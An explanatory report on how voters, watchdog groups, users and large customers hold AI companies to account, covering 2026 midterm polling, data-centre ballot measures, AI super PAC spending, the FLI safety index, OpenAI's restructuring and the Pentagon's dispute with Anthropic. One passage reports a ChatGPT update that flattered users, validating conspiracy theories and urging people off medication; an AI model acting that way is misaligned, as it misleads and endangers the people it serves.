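| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding one's vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5% said AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% said AI |
| Cygnal, November | What drove one's vote | 1% said AI, the lowest of the options |
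| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% said crucial or major |

All of these results could come from the same people. Among 100 voters, for example, 56 might think AI is developing too fast and rank it third, behind the economy and health care. The other 44 might ignore AI when they vote, though eight of them also think it is developing too fast. In that case, 64% would tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, 56% would call it a major factor in their vote, and none would name it as the most important issue.

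Naming an issue in the question also reminds people of it, whereas people choosing freely mention only what is already on their minds. The categories overlap too. Someone who fears that a data centre will raise their electricity bill may well answer "the economy", which came first in the New York Times/Siena poll with 22%. NBC's question covered AI and data centres together, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about the safety of AI models. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took exit polling to mean that data centres were a top issue for most voters, but a voter can count ten issues as major factors, so a major factor isn't necessarily a top issue.

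A better way to rank issues is a maxdiff experiment, in which respondents repeatedly pick the most important of a few issues and the pollster builds a full ranking from their choices. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used this method in March and placed AI 30th of 40 issues, though AI was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

To measure salience directly, a pollster would need to find out who would have voted differently if the candidates had agreed about AI. None of these questions does that. Many people who called data centres a major factor would probably have voted for the same party anyway.

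Even a small group of voters can matter if its members do switch. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety political network Public First, argued that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". If 1% of voters chose on AI alone and split 80 to 20 instead of evenly, the margin would change by 0.6 percentage points, or 1,800 votes in a House race with 300,000 voters. Few races are close enough for that to change the result.

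Campaigns evidently thought that the subject moved some votes. Hashim and colleagues reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising by money spent, ahead of crime. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaigns pay for their advertisements, so this is better evidence of salience than poll answers are. But they mostly brought up AI to talk about other issues, such as tax breaks for developers or the cost of electricity. Hashim and colleagues singled out an unusual advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction.

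### When both parties look the same

Voters who were paying attention to AI may still have ranked it low because they saw no difference between the candidates on it. In the inequality p × B > C, the benefit B of a vote is the difference between what the two candidates would do. If both would regulate AI in the same way, B is zero for someone who votes only on AI, however much it frightens them.

The two parties offered voters similar positions on most AI questions. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats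 1.97.

This may explain a very different result reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In an exit poll publicised by the campaign group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power had an obvious interest in that finding, but the parties did differ on data centres, so it makes sense that voters saw a difference.

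### Forty of 41 local votes

Local measures let people vote directly on data centres. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported building them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

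People harmed by a data centre can easily tell that they are. In PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complained of noise, falling property values, higher utility bills and water use. A neighbour therefore has a much larger stake than someone 500 miles away, and much more influence.

We can estimate how much more from Wilmington, a small city in Ohio, where residents wanted to overturn a rezoning for a proposed $6 billion data centre. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, they needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor, which means about 3,200 people voted in that election. Suppose the same number voted on the data centre, and any yes share between 40% and 60% was equally likely. Only one of the roughly 640 possible counts would be a tie, so a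 single vote would have about a 1 in 640 chance of deciding the outcome.

That is nearly 16,000 times the earlier letter-writer's chance of 1 in 10 million. A homeowner who expected to lose $10,000 on their house would gain about $16 on average by voting, slightly more than the $15 that half an hour is worth at $30 an hour. The letter-writer, with the same $10,000 at stake, could expect to gain a tenth of a cent.

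The chance of casting the deciding vote would be much smaller if everyone expected a landslide, which was a reasonable guess in some places. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure to restrict financial support for large developments such as data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). But people already at the polling station in November needed perhaps ten seconds to answer one more question. That time is worth 8 cents, so answering is worthwhile for the homeowner if their chance of being decisive is at least 1 in 120,000.

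For the same reason, the vote is weak evidence of effort. Collecting signatures takes many evenings, so it is a better sign that people cared. It is also how one person can do the most. In Wilmington, a volunteer who collected 100 valid signatures would have supplied 9% of those needed.

These results fit the theory of rational apathy well. People acted where the harm was close to them, they had substantial influence and acting took little time. Model safety is different because the risk is spread over everyone and no town can vote on it.

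The 40 out of 41 result overstates how strongly the whole country would vote the same way, because measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But surveys suggest that opposition was common elsewhere too. Newsweek cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of people who voted opposed one.

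Local costs may not explain all of the opposition to data centres. At a Newsweek event that Mills covered, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. He also found that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly on the measures, even though the parties' politicians disagreed.

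If Persily is right, some voters used a question about land to express a view about AI. This would count against the narrowest version of the theory, in which people act only to protect their own finances. It suggests that people will act on a diffuse worry when someone gives them an easy, concrete way to do so.

Local bans on data centres have not necessarily made AI safer. A ban solves the neighbours' problem by moving the noise to another county, but a developer can train the same model there, with the same risks. Only a large number of bans would affect AI development as a whole. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Bans on that scale would slow the industry, but they still wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

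### Super PAC money and the Democratic wave

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks got most of the attention. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future shows how a small group with large stakes can organise. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors.

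It then spent much less than that. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts its spending at $28.4 million by mid-October. Even with another $10 million before the election, it would have accounted for less than half of the $79 million.

Some of its trouble came from within the industry. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and an adviser to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving. The employees had an influence over Brockman that no voter has over a donor, because he depends on them and there are few enough of them for each to be heard.

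In the general election, the most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim described this as the only competitive race that Leading the Future spent money on.

Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so Graham's loss is not good evidence that voters punished him for taking the industry's money. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. He concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

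Stan cites a tally of the closest races that supports his view. Most Republicans in those races lost, whichever side of the AI industry had backed them. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Republicans with pro-safety backing should have done noticeably better.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. That figure also means little unless it is compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of any 15 losers to be boosters by chance alone.

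Data centres may still have added to the Democrats' gains in some places. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. All three states have many of them, so the issue affected a lot of voters personally. Nobody has yet worked out how many votes it won.

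A super PAC's win rate is also a poor measure of influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future was modelled. Fairshake backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and picked at random in the other 18 races would win 83 of 92 on average, or 90%, without changing any result.

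AI donors also put money into safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money spent on a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may earn the legislator's goodwill. The industry may therefore have gained from its spending despite its defeats on election night.

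### What $23 million did to Alex Bores

A primary is a cleaner test of the effect of campaign spending because all the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th Congressional District. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

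Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it was outspent by nearly two to one, so money alone can't explain the defeat. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. The industry helped defeat one of the best-known sponsors of AI regulation, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The hostile advertising may have been aimed at other legislators. If they learn that sponsoring an AI bill can bring $8 million of it, some will decide not to sponsor one, and their decision won't show up in any election result. White similarly argues that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' power in Congress comes from fear of them. But the same legislators also saw that a sponsor can attract $15 million in support. After South Carolina, Hashim expected legislators to be less afraid of the industry's money.

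### Anthropic pays for part of the public's case

Much of the pro-safety money also came from people who build AI. Anthropic, which would be subject to the congressional oversight that the campaign seeks, has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the Public First super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Hashim and Irwin report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also helped fund the safety side.

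Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections, according to Sledge. The gift could still increase election spending by freeing up other money. Suppose a network has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend half on lobbying and half on elections. If Anthropic pays for the lobbying, the network can spend the whole $10 million on elections without breaking the condition.

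On a favourable reading, Anthropic solved a free-rider problem. Going by the AP-NORC poll, about 170 million American adults would say that AI is developing too fast. They could match the $40 million by giving about 25 cents each, but they have not done so, for the reasons Olson gave, and a donor with a larger stake gave the money instead. Anthropic would also have to obey the rules that Public First wants. A company that only wanted to avoid oversight could have given to Leading the Future or kept its money.

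The less favourable reading is that Anthropic is buying influence over how strictly Congress will regulate it. Diamond's investors had to worry about whether their monitor was honest, and they would have worried far more if the borrower had paid the monitor. A group that relies on Anthropic, and candidates who hope for the group's support, may campaign hard for rules that Anthropic already follows and quietly drop the ones Anthropic dislikes. The $40 million gift was also small for Anthropic, at about a quarter of 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Hashim and colleagues report for the first half of 2026.

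Both readings can be true, since a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer its own version. Public First's support for Bores isn't evidence for one over the other, because both predict the same behaviour as long as Anthropic and the public want the same rules. Public First's conduct during a disagreement, such as the one between Anthropic and safety advocates over Anthropic's leaked draft bill, could be. Campaigning for a stronger bill against its donor's wishes would be good evidence of independence.

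The question would matter less if there were other donors. Hashim and Irwin mention two newer pro-safety groups: Guardrails Alliance, which announced $1.65 million in new donations in October, and Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending. Both sums are much smaller than Anthropic's gift, so for now a legislator who wants to regulate Anthropic more strictly than it would like can expect much less help than Bores received.

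## Watchdog groups: safety scorecards and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring

A group that only publishes criticism needs far less money than one that fights elections. If it takes 20 hours to read what one AI company publishes about safety, comparing nine companies would take 180 hours, worth $5,400 at $30 an hour. Hardly anyone will do that. A watchdog group might do the work properly for $1 million a year and put the results online, where each extra reader costs it almost nothing.

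Free-riding would probably keep a million people from giving $1 each. A foundation that can pay the whole $1 million has no such reason to hold back, because its chance of determining whether the report exists is close to 1. Staff also contribute when their belief in the work leads them to accept less than an AI company would pay.

The drawback is that the Future of Life Institute depends on a few donors. It has more than 35 full-time staff (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). Elon Musk supported it early on (The Star, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025), and in 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million at the time. With that much money, the institute doesn't have to please companies or subscribers. But the public has no more influence over its priorities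 than over those of the groups behind California's AI bills.

### How the institute grades AI companies

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The index's 37 indicators cover topics such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and military use of AI. The institute's staff collected the evidence from public documents and a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

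The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December edition.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
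| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Small differences in score mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by 0.03 points. If one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one domain, its score would have risen by at least 0.024, about what it needed to get the C+ back. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one reviewer's grade to explain.

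The five companies that answered the questionnaire also ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but reviewers also had little to credit when a company disclosed nothing, so the grades measure openness as well as safety. The institute cannot verify what companies report, or judge practices they rarely disclose, such as how much they spend to protect their models from theft.

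Editions are also hard to compare, because the 2026 one added indicators for safety incidents and military use. xAI fell partly because of the Grok images, which reviewers criticised.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing reward companies for cooperating with the institute, by answering its questionnaire and by endorsing a statement it promoted that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, which sponsored California's AI safety bills and opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Revanur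 graded OpenAI more harshly than the others did.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, the files that make them run, because their customers choose their own safety controls. Mistral has a point, since one indicator is whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once anyone can download it. But the removal of safeguards is also a real danger of releasing weights, and it would be odd for a safety index to leave it out.

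### Whether the grades changed anything

Companies' public replies to the December edition committed them to very little. OpenAI told reporters that it tests its models rigorously, and Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advance. According to The Star, xAI sent what looked like an automated reply that read "Legacy media lies". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July that the questionnaire was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He has a reason to believe this, though he is also better placed than most people to know.

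Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a real change. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic said its policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon. The institute published its grades on 2 December. By 18 December Anthropic had released a policy explaining how staff can report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The grades can't have caused the plan, because Anthropic had described it before they were published, but the survey's question may have helped.

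The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, had also been campaigning since July for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. Its open letter, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the institute's index. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That may be too generous, because California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, was about to take effect. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after a row over its restrictive agreements with departing staff. By mid-2026 no other company in the index had published one.

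But the institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies' average transparency score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100, although it had also made some of its criteria stricter. A bad grade may be enough to get a company to publish a document, but it does not seem enough to make one give up an advantage over its rivals.

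### The campaign over OpenAI's charity

Watchdogs had more success when they could take their case to an official with legal power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. The charity would have received shares but given up control.

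The charity was meant to benefit humanity, which is about as diffuse an interest as there can be. In the United States, members of the public generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general. For OpenAI, those were the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

Two coalitions lobbied the attorneys general of California and Delaware. EyesOnOpenAI, a group of more than 50 California nonprofits and other community organizations, wanted the state to protect the charity's assets. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025 from former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, asked both attorneys general to keep the charity in control. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic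 leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

In June the Midas Project, a very small watchdog group, and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*. The report gathered evidence about OpenAI's plan to lift the caps on investors' returns, complaints of rushed safety work, agreements that had discouraged former staff from criticising the company, and possible conflicts of interest in chief executive Sam Altman's investments. Most of this came from news reports, court papers and OpenAI's own documents. The Midas Project could compile it with little effort because journalists and insiders had already done most of the work of getting the information out.

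The attorneys general allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, on conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the charity can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
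- OpenAI must give notice of major changes to its governance.

The final restructuring was much better for the critics than the original plan, but it didn't give them everything they wanted. It removed the caps on returns and left the foundation with about 26% of the shares. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be checking their own decisions.

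It is hard to say how much the campaigners contributed. The attorneys general had the power to act without them, and Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan. He had also offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to justify a low valuation. But the campaigners gave two busy public offices free legal arguments and evidence that people cared. Even a small influence on the outcome could have been valuable, because with OpenAI valued at $500 billion, each percentage point of the company was worth $5 billion to the charity.

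### Subpoenas to the critics

While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted information on everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

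OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in court by filing a brief, and that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to find out who was funding them and whether they were working with him. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's question was fair, because Musk owned a competing AI company and the public should also want to know if he was secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI. But a list of donors would have mostly answered it, and the demands went well beyond that. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

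If a lawyer charging $500 an hour needed 60 hours to respond to a subpoena, it would cost $30,000. That is negligible for OpenAI but a tenth of the budget of a group that spends $300,000 a year. The subpoena raises C in the inequality p × B > C, both for the watchdog and for anyone who might talk to it. A former employee may stay silent if their messages could end up with OpenAI's lawyers. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoena.

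Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for public whistleblowing policies. AIWI would not name the company.

### Can ordinary users supply the evidence?

Users see far more of what AI systems do than any watchdog's staff can. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Researchers call this kind of scrutiny by users "everyday algorithm auditing".

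Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026, first posted in 2025) that the public was lucky with this fault, because it affected nearly everybody and made for funny posts. Posts about a fault that is dull or affects only a few people, they say, won't spread. They propose that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience to an administrator, who would combine the reports over time and act once a pattern emerged, for instance by withdrawing an update or gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

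Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Analysis of its reports helped establish that heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was mostly a risk for younger men. They contrast it with the federal database of complaints about banks. Banks have to answer each complaint, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from looking at the complaints together.

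They accept that people may not take part, because reporting is a nuisance or because they have never heard of the reporting system. Free-riding is a much smaller problem for the most popular AI systems than for obscure ones. Suppose a chatbot harms one in 10,000 of its 100 million users, and only 1% of those harmed report it. The administrator gets 100 reports, probably enough to notice a pattern. If a hiring tool harms the same share of 100,000 job applicants, that is ten people, and most likely none of them reports it.

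Who reports matters more. If young people complain three times as often as old people about the same fault, the fault will seem to affect mainly the young. Dai and colleagues also worry about people flooding the system with false reports, as happens with online reviews.

Developers don't have to act even on good evidence. Volunteers for the software nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and their reports showed that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube commented publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. A developer that collects the reports itself can keep them private, and Meta's handling of scam reports gives little reason to trust that arrangement.

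Outside administrators usually depend on foundations, and Dai and colleagues note that many disappear. UberCheats, a browser extension they cite, no longer exists. An organisation that buys an AI system may be the most promising administrator. A hospital that uses an AI tool to write up appointments can collect mistakes from its doctors, warn them about common ones and press the supplier to fix them. It has reason to do this without a grant because it has its own patients and budget to protect.

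### How organisations respond when people object

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found four kinds of challengers. Individuals mostly acted after an AI system had harmed them. Public-interest groups supported those individuals or took up harms spread over many people. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators also joined disputes, often when gaps in the law meant they could not simply give orders.

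The organisations they challenged tended to resist, in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said it only supplied hiring software, so discrimination was its clients' responsibility. A court disagreed. |
| Deny or play down the harm | An eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, then admitted the problem. |
| Limit who can object, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York company. It lost. |
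| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called the algorithm that graded British school-leavers "robust". Student protests forced its withdrawal. |
| Keep the details secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas adjusted some individuals' home care but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut it. |

Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, so their study can't show how often challengers win. Many of the defences in the table failed, but weaker challengers may have given up before anyone recorded their disputes.

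Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious and one institution was clearly responsible and had an alternative it could easily adopt. Challengers did badly when the harm lay in the future and their demands threatened an organisation's main interests. One example is the 2023 open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models. The OpenAI campaign faced both obstacles and still achieved something, most likely because OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, whereas companies could ignore the pause letter without anyone's permission.

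Winning in court may not end a dispute either. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people whose budgets the state had cut argued instead that it had given them no fair chance to challenge the cuts. In 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement for the formula, but the state still hadn't fully introduced it when Pi and colleagues wrote, 14 years into the dispute. A watchdog funded by one-year grants would have had to renew them 13 times to follow the case that long.

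## Large customers: banks, the Pentagon and the terms they demand

A company that buys AI for its own business has reason to scrutinise it without a grant, because it loses money when the product fails. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, and each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that costs the bank $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A $100,000 review by the bank's security staff that halved the chance of failure would reduce the expected loss by $500,000. A consumer with a 2% chance of losing $500 would save only $5 on average by halving it, and 20 hours of checking would take $600 worth of their time.

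The bank also has far more influence than the consumer. It can refuse to sign until the supplier fixes a problem, or refuse to renew later. A supplier that stands to lose $5 million a year will usually listen. In its advice on cyber resilience, JPMorganChase tells firms that a failure at a key provider is "your incident to manage, regardless of where the fault lies".

Large customers still duplicate one another's work. If 200 banks each spend $100,000 reviewing the same supplier, together they spend $20 million to learn much the same thing. By Diamond's reasoning, a single shared review would be better, provided the banks can trust the reviewer.

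### From the questionnaire to the termination clause

A buyer usually starts by sending the supplier a security questionnaire, asking, for example, who can see the buyer's data and how the supplier stores passwords. Questionnaires are cheap, but they rely on the supplier's description of itself, and the answers can be out of date within months.

A buyer can gather its own evidence by testing an agent before deployment. The chatbot user in the earlier example needed about eight years to have the 30,000 trouble-free conversations that would show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A bank can run 30,000 test conversations in a few days, for $15,000 if each costs 50 cents to run and check. Even so, an agent that answers a million emails a year could pass this test and still fail up to 100 times in that year.

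The contract deals with what the buyer can't find out in advance. Audit rights let the buyer, or an auditor it trusts, inspect the supplier's records and systems to check whether the supplier answered the questionnaire truthfully. An incident-notice clause requires the supplier to report a break-in or serious fault within a set time, so the buyer can disconnect the product. The clause is only useful if the supplier notices the problem and admits it.

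Under an indemnity, the supplier promises to pay for certain losses, which gives it a financial reason to prevent them. But suppliers usually cap the amount. If the cap in the bank's contract is two years' fees, or $10 million, the bank would bear the other $40 million of a $50 million loss.

A termination clause lets the buyer end the contract early if the supplier breaks its promises. The threat to use it is credible only if the buyer has an alternative. A bank that would need 18 months to replace a supplier gains little leverage by threatening to leave immediately.

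### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, told software companies in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) to treat security as at least as important as launching new products. He wanted products to be secure by default, and he wanted suppliers to provide continuous evidence that their protections work instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

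Opet argued that businesses now get most of their software as an online service from a few large suppliers, so a break-in at one can spread to its customers immediately. Over three years, incidents at JPMorgan's suppliers had forced the bank to cut some of them off while it dealt with the damage. Greenberg reports in *JPMorgan CISO Calls for 'Urgent' Overhaul of Third-party Vendor Security* that one software problem in 2024 affected more than 450,000 people.

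Opet's main example was an AI service that organises calendars. Such a service may connect directly to a company's email, using a digital token in place of a password, so attackers who take over the service can also read confidential messages. He warned that the rapid growth of AI agents was spreading such risks to every organisation.

He worried about what attackers could do to the bank through an AI product. He did not ask how developers test models for dangerous abilities, or whether their systems treat people fairly. The letter does not require suppliers to document their training data or fairness assessments, although Buckley (2025) said it did in *Infrastructure for Trust*.

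The letter got attention, but there is much less evidence that suppliers changed. SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve* called it one of the most talked-about moments of that year's RSA Conference, a large security event. In TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience*, a software supplier replied that the warning would be no great surprise to many in the industry. If so, suppliers already knew about the problem and lacked a strong enough reason to fix it.

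Opet's open letter named no offenders and set no deadline. JPMorgan's requirements for suppliers are in a separate document, JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), which the bank revised that December. A supplier that wants the bank's business has to take those requirements more seriously than the letter.

Opet thought the best way to start was for customers to reject risky connections until suppliers offered something better. A commentator in CPO Magazine likewise expected no change until more customers demanded it. But a company that refuses alone gives up a useful product and probably changes little, while every customer benefits if enough of them refuse. So free-riding is a problem for large companies too, though a much smaller one than for consumers, because a few dozen banks could agree on common demands.

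In a later statement, JPMorganChase still described supplier checks as often "point-in-time", much the same complaint Opet had made about annual reviews. The bank asked for standardised digital evidence, including "ingredient lists" for AI components, which would cut the cost of each check. It also wanted regulators to oversee critical suppliers directly. JPMorgan would benefit if somebody else did part of its monitoring, but it is also admitting that one of the world's largest banks can't do all of it alone.

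### What the Pentagon checked and what it refused to accept

The Pentagon has even more reason than a bank to check its suppliers, since a faulty system could get soldiers killed. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in unusual detail how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

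Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests. Once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

The Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security customers. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

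In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all such limits and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Under pressure from the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before the dispute became public, but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He added in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had offered to help make such weapons more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

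Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier that can attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

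In March Anthropic replied that its two exceptions covered broad types of use, and that decisions about operations belonged to the military. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the exceptions would have restricted it little except in borderline cases, where it matters most who decides.

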